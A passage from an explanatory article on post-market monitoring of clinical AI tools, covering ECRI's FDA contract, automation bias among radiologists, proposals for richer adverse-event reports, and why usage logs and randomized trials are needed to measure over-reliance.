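ECRI, one of the patient safety organizations whose hospital reports Mardon and colleagues analyzed, has a contract with the FDA to help develop a way to evaluate how AI devices perform over time in the places where clinicians use them. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable.

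A program could keep the same accuracy for years while its users came to rely on it more and gradually stopped checking it, and researchers who studied only the program would not detect the change.

Schabacker questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides. If a clinician only glances at an X-ray that AI has interpreted, the hospital doesn't know how often such reviews catch serious errors. An audit of those reviews would measure reliance quite directly, but Schabacker did not describe one as part of the FDA contract.

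ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Because this collection is new, ECRI could ask about the clinician's judgment from the start, without waiting for the FDA to change its form.

### Objections to asking for more

Longer forms take time, and MedTech Dive reports that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI tools. Asking these questions about every interrupted scan would waste time. If the Macquarie team's sample is representative, the questions would apply to at most about one in six events (43 of 266, made up of 25 algorithm errors and 18 use problems). Software could fill in the output, version and times automatically, but the fields that need a person's answer are more likely to stay blank, as many existing fields do.

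Clinicians also have good reason to fear a question about their judgment. If a radiologist writes "I accepted the result without looking at the left lung," a patient's lawyer could use that statement against the radiologist. The rule that a report is not an admission of fault offers limited reassurance if the narrative is public and the lawyer can work out which case it describes.

One solution is to split the report, sending the facts about the output and the other evidence to MAUDE and the clinician's account to a patient safety organization that collects reports in confidence. Researchers would then need permission to link the two. Even without the clinician's account, the public report could still show that the output was wrong and that contrary evidence existed, which is more than most reports show now.

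Hindsight is a more basic difficulty. A nodule looks obvious once everyone knows it was cancer, and a doctor asked about it 18 months later may sincerely misremember what they thought. A hospital could test whether the nodule was visible by mixing the old scan with others and showing them to several radiologists who know neither the outcome nor the program's result. If eight of ten see the nodule, evidence against the program's result was visible, but this would not show what the original radiologist saw.

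The only good remedy for that is to record the first judgment before the program displays its result. This takes extra time and may change behavior, since people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to drop it. Their reluctance could protect patients from the program's errors, but it could also harm patients by leading clinicians to reject correct results.

### What only usage logs or trials can show

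Better forms can add detail about events that someone has noticed, but they can't reveal events that nobody notices. They also can't show how common automation bias is without a count of uses. Twenty well-documented cases would be alarming for a program that has read 1,000 scans, but much less so for one that has read a million.

A researcher can't tell from the number of scans alone how often radiologists accept wrong results. The researcher also needs to know how often the program was wrong, which means checking a sample of the patients it cleared. Suppose a program wrongly clears 500 scans with a visible nodule and, according to the logs, radiologists sign normal reports for 200 of them. They would have accepted the wrong result 40% of the time.

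Even that figure includes both misses caused by misplaced trust and ordinary oversights. Separating the two requires a trial that randomizes whether the radiologist sees the program's result. If radiologists working without the program miss 30% of the same 500 nodules, they would have missed about 150 anyway, and the program's wrong results account for the other 50 of the 200 misses. A report on any one of the 200 could not show whether it was among those 50 unless the radiologist had recorded a judgment before seeing the result.
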